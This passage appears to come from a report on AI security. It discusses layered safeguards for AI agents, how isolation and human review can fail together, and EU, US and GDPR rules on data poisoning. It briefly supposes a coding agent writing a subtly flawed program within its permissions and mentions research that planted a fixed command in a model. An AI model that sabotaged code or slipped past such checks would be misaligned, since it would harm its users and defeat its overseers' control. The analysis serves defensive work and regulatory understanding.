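Several safeguards together can be much stronger than one. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* compares them to slices of cheese whose holes rarely line up. Suppose isolation blocks 95 percent of harmful commands and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the rest. The share that gets through is

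0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent

if the two checks fail independently. They may not. A harmful package from an approved registry could pass the isolation rules because its source is on the list, and the reviewer might approve it for the same reason. Review also takes time. At one minute each, 300 requests would take five hours a day, and a hurried reviewer will catch fewer harmful ones.

Some harmful actions also require only the permissions that a system needs to do its job. A coding agent has to write code, so restricting its access will not stop it from writing a program with a subtle flaw. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a planted behaviour that adapts to each project could be as durable as the fixed command they planted.

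### What authorities ask for

The May 2025 guidance by the NSA and its partners is voluntary, though CISA encouraged organisations to review it. AI 100-2, published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It classifies attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning, and the defences against them.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine where the data came from and look for gaps. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning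 and other attacks.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

These duties may not apply to many of the systems discussed above. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The network monitor would therefore probably not count as high-risk, and neither would an ordinary coding assistant. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

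Other EU laws can still apply. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* lists the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers training data that contain personal information.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by the NSA and its partners | Nobody | Which sources to trust and how to filter them |
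| NIST AI 100-2 | Nobody | Which defences suit a system |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | How representative and free of errors the data must be |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | What level of security is appropriate |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations responsible for processing personal data | What security measures match the risk |

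Neither article of the AI Act sets a maximum error rate for training data or a minimum recall for a filter. A provider whose filter catches 90 percent of planted documents would have to justify that figure based on the system's purpose and the harm the remaining documents could do.
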